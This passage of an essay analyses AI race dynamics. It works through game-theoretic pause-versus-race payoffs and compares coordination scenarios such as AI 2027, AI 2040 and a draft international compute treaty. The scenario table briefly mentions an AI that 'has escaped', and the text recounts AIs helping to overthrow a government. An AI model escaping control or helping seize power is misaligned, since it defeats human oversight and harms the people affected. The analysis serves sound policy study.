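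How much trust does A need? Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B will pause, and let c be the cost of any racing. Pausing is worth 3q + (1 − c)(1 − q) to A on average, and racing is worth (4 − c)q + (2 − c)(1 − q). Pausing is better when

q > 1/c

At a cost of 2, A has to think B is more likely than not to pause. At a cost of 10, a chance of about 10% is enough. A frightening event therefore reduces the trust needed for cooperation, but never to zero.

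If only A believes the warning, both companies race. B still has the payoffs in the left-hand column, so it races. A knows this and races too, even though it expects the result to be terrible. The same can happen when both companies believe the warning but each doubts that the other does. If A thinks there is a 40% chance that B was convinced, A races at a cost of 2, and so does B if it has the same doubt.

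A company that thinks the danger is small may not want a deal at all. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who are always unsafe both do better than two who are always safe, leaving aside the risk that builds up over time. Mutual safety is better for both only when that risk can exceed about 13%. A company that puts the risk at 5% has no reason to sign, however trustworthy the other side is.

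The table also assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If each racing company instead adds 2 points of harm, A gets −2 when both race and −1 when it pauses alone, so pausing is better for A whatever B does. Reality is probably in between. If each racer independently had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, one company stopping alone would cut the total risk from 19% to 10%. Executives who say that stopping alone is pointless because somebody else will build the same thing are assuming that a second racer adds no risk.

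Even so, a shared fright improves the situation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve this easier kind of game. A company has more reason to cooperate when it is surer that its partner will match its choice, and inspections can provide that assurance. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) calls cooperation a major challenge for players of AI race games. It reports that races developed between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states, and that humanity's survival came down to a roll of the dice in virtually all the games.

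### Restraint without an agreement

Perhaps companies could slow down without agreeing to anything. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm sees what the other is doing and responds.

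When the danger is low, both firms race. In a middle range, either racing or pacing can last, as in the right-hand column of the table. When the danger is high, only pacing can last. A firm that stops no longer loses the race to a reckless rival, because a rival that takes the lead has its own reason to wait for safety research to catch up. This is more encouraging for optimists than the small game, since a sufficiently alarming event could bring about restraint by itself.

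The event would have to be very alarming. Let k be the yearly growth rate of each firm's profits when both race, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. In the simplest version, where the danger is the same however far AI runs ahead, pacing together pays better than racing together only if the yearly hazard is above

(1 − g)k

Suppose profits grow at 50% a year during a race and safety research moves half as fast as AI can advance. The threshold is then a disaster rate of 25% a year, or a 22% chance of disaster in the first year. Below that, two firms would rather race even if they trusted each other completely. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms care only about their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier if the firms also counted anyone else's losses.

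Both firms in the model also know how high the danger is, so neither has to convince the other. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder. Companies that keep their best models internal make this worse.

Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about openness, as teams in their race model take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. But those teams choose only once, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react when they see a rival pull ahead. If the real race is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leak about a secret AI could help people slow down even if it reveals nothing about misalignment.

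### One country alone

An agreement would also be unnecessary if action by one company or country were enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They want a halt that could last decades.

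Six months would be more than enough in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain goes from the vote to an aligned model, Safer-2, in about three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about the technical work. If alignment takes several years, a pause by one country would end long before the work is done. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a joint pause by the United States and China, without other countries, would last only a couple of years.

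A country could also become strong enough not to need other countries' agreement. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers three things that could stop competition from pushing the world towards an outcome almost nobody wants: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a defensive advantage so large that each actor can safely ignore its rivals. Without coordination or that kind of defence, only world government remains, and the slowdown ending finishes with one. Around 2030 the AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a federation that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

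The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* avoids extinction without a human deal between the great powers, but only because one of them wins. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the later *AI 2040* scenario, describe the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A reader who agrees with them wouldn't count the slowdown ending as a success.

### Preparing the deal beforehand

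Preparing an exceptional response in advance could make it more routine. The AI Futures Project tries this in *AI 2040*, its recommended plan, in which the United States and China make a deal before anyone builds superintelligence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote some of *AI 2040*, explains that America is wise in the story "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably.

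The deal is supposed to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make. They track down existing chips through customer records and electricity use, and move them into datacentres that the other side's inspectors can enter. The project estimates that this would find 98.5% of all chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. China has a reason to sign because it is losing and would welcome an enforced tie.

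In the small game, inspections raise q, because each side can see whether the other has paused, and they also reduce the benefit of secret racing. The United States does something exceptional by giving up its lead. The plan at least answers the usual objection that America can't stop because China won't.

Preparing an agreement in advance is fairly ordinary. In the summer of 1958, five years before the test-ban treaty, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues have written a full draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. They concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, but argue that leaders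 who suddenly want a deal will need something ready to negotiate over.

*AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt that preparation is enough. In its scenario, both governments are frightened in December 2027 and have already worked on the necessary inspections, but the talks still fail because of pride and mistrust. When the same group wrote a story in which the deal goes through, it assumed that America was unusually wise. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring datacentres would take one or two years to get ready, so work on it has to start well before governments are frightened. The monitoring would stop working if researchers found a way to train dangerous AI on a few scattered computers.

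Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the project's Thomas Larsen as saying that the plan's changes would spread AI development over many years, maybe a decade, when it might otherwise take one year. The slower pace could also make later warnings more useful by giving people longer to respond. But a government has to accept the plan before those warnings arrive, when it has less reason to be afraid.

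### Which stories pass?

| Scenario | Does it avoid exceptional coordination? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, slowdown ending | No | Five rivals give up their projects for token payments, and the winners share power |
| AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, leaked memo | Yes, but nobody is rescued | The President acts alone, after the AI has escaped |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | No, and it doesn't claim to | America gives up its lead in a verified deal with China |
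| Hobbhahn and colleagues, US–China cooperation | No | Every relevant power has to be highly willing |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, "Accident and regulation" | Unclear | Many governments have to pass strict rules and keep them |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, "Apollo Project for AI" | Unclear | The leader can act alone, but others have to accept its offer and stop |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues, constant testing | Yes | Companies find and fix faults as they already do |
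| Karnofsky's two earlier stories | No | A careful leader and strong monitors cooperate from the start |
| Karnofsky's "Success without dignity" | Yes | Early AIs turn out to be safe enough, and people use them sensibly |

The two success stories that pass depend on AI being easy enough to test or fairly harmless. Their writers acknowledge this, but neither story offers much to someone who expects AI to leave little room for error.

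"Apollo Project for AI" could avoid assuming coordination if one government got far enough ahead to pay the others to stop, but such a large lead is doubtful. The bargain is more plausible because states have accepted similar ones. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for money, fuel and security assurances. After Russia's invasions, though, other governments may want more than assurances.

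"Accident and regulation" is the best test of whether governments ordinarily cooperate after a shared fright, because a worldwide crash would frighten them all at once. In November 2010, two years after Lehman Brothers failed, the G20 leaders endorsed tougher capital rules that put some limits on their own countries' leading banks. Countries phased the rules in over most of the next decade. Hobbhahn and colleagues set their accident around 2040, in a world where AI develops slowly enough for that kind of response to work.
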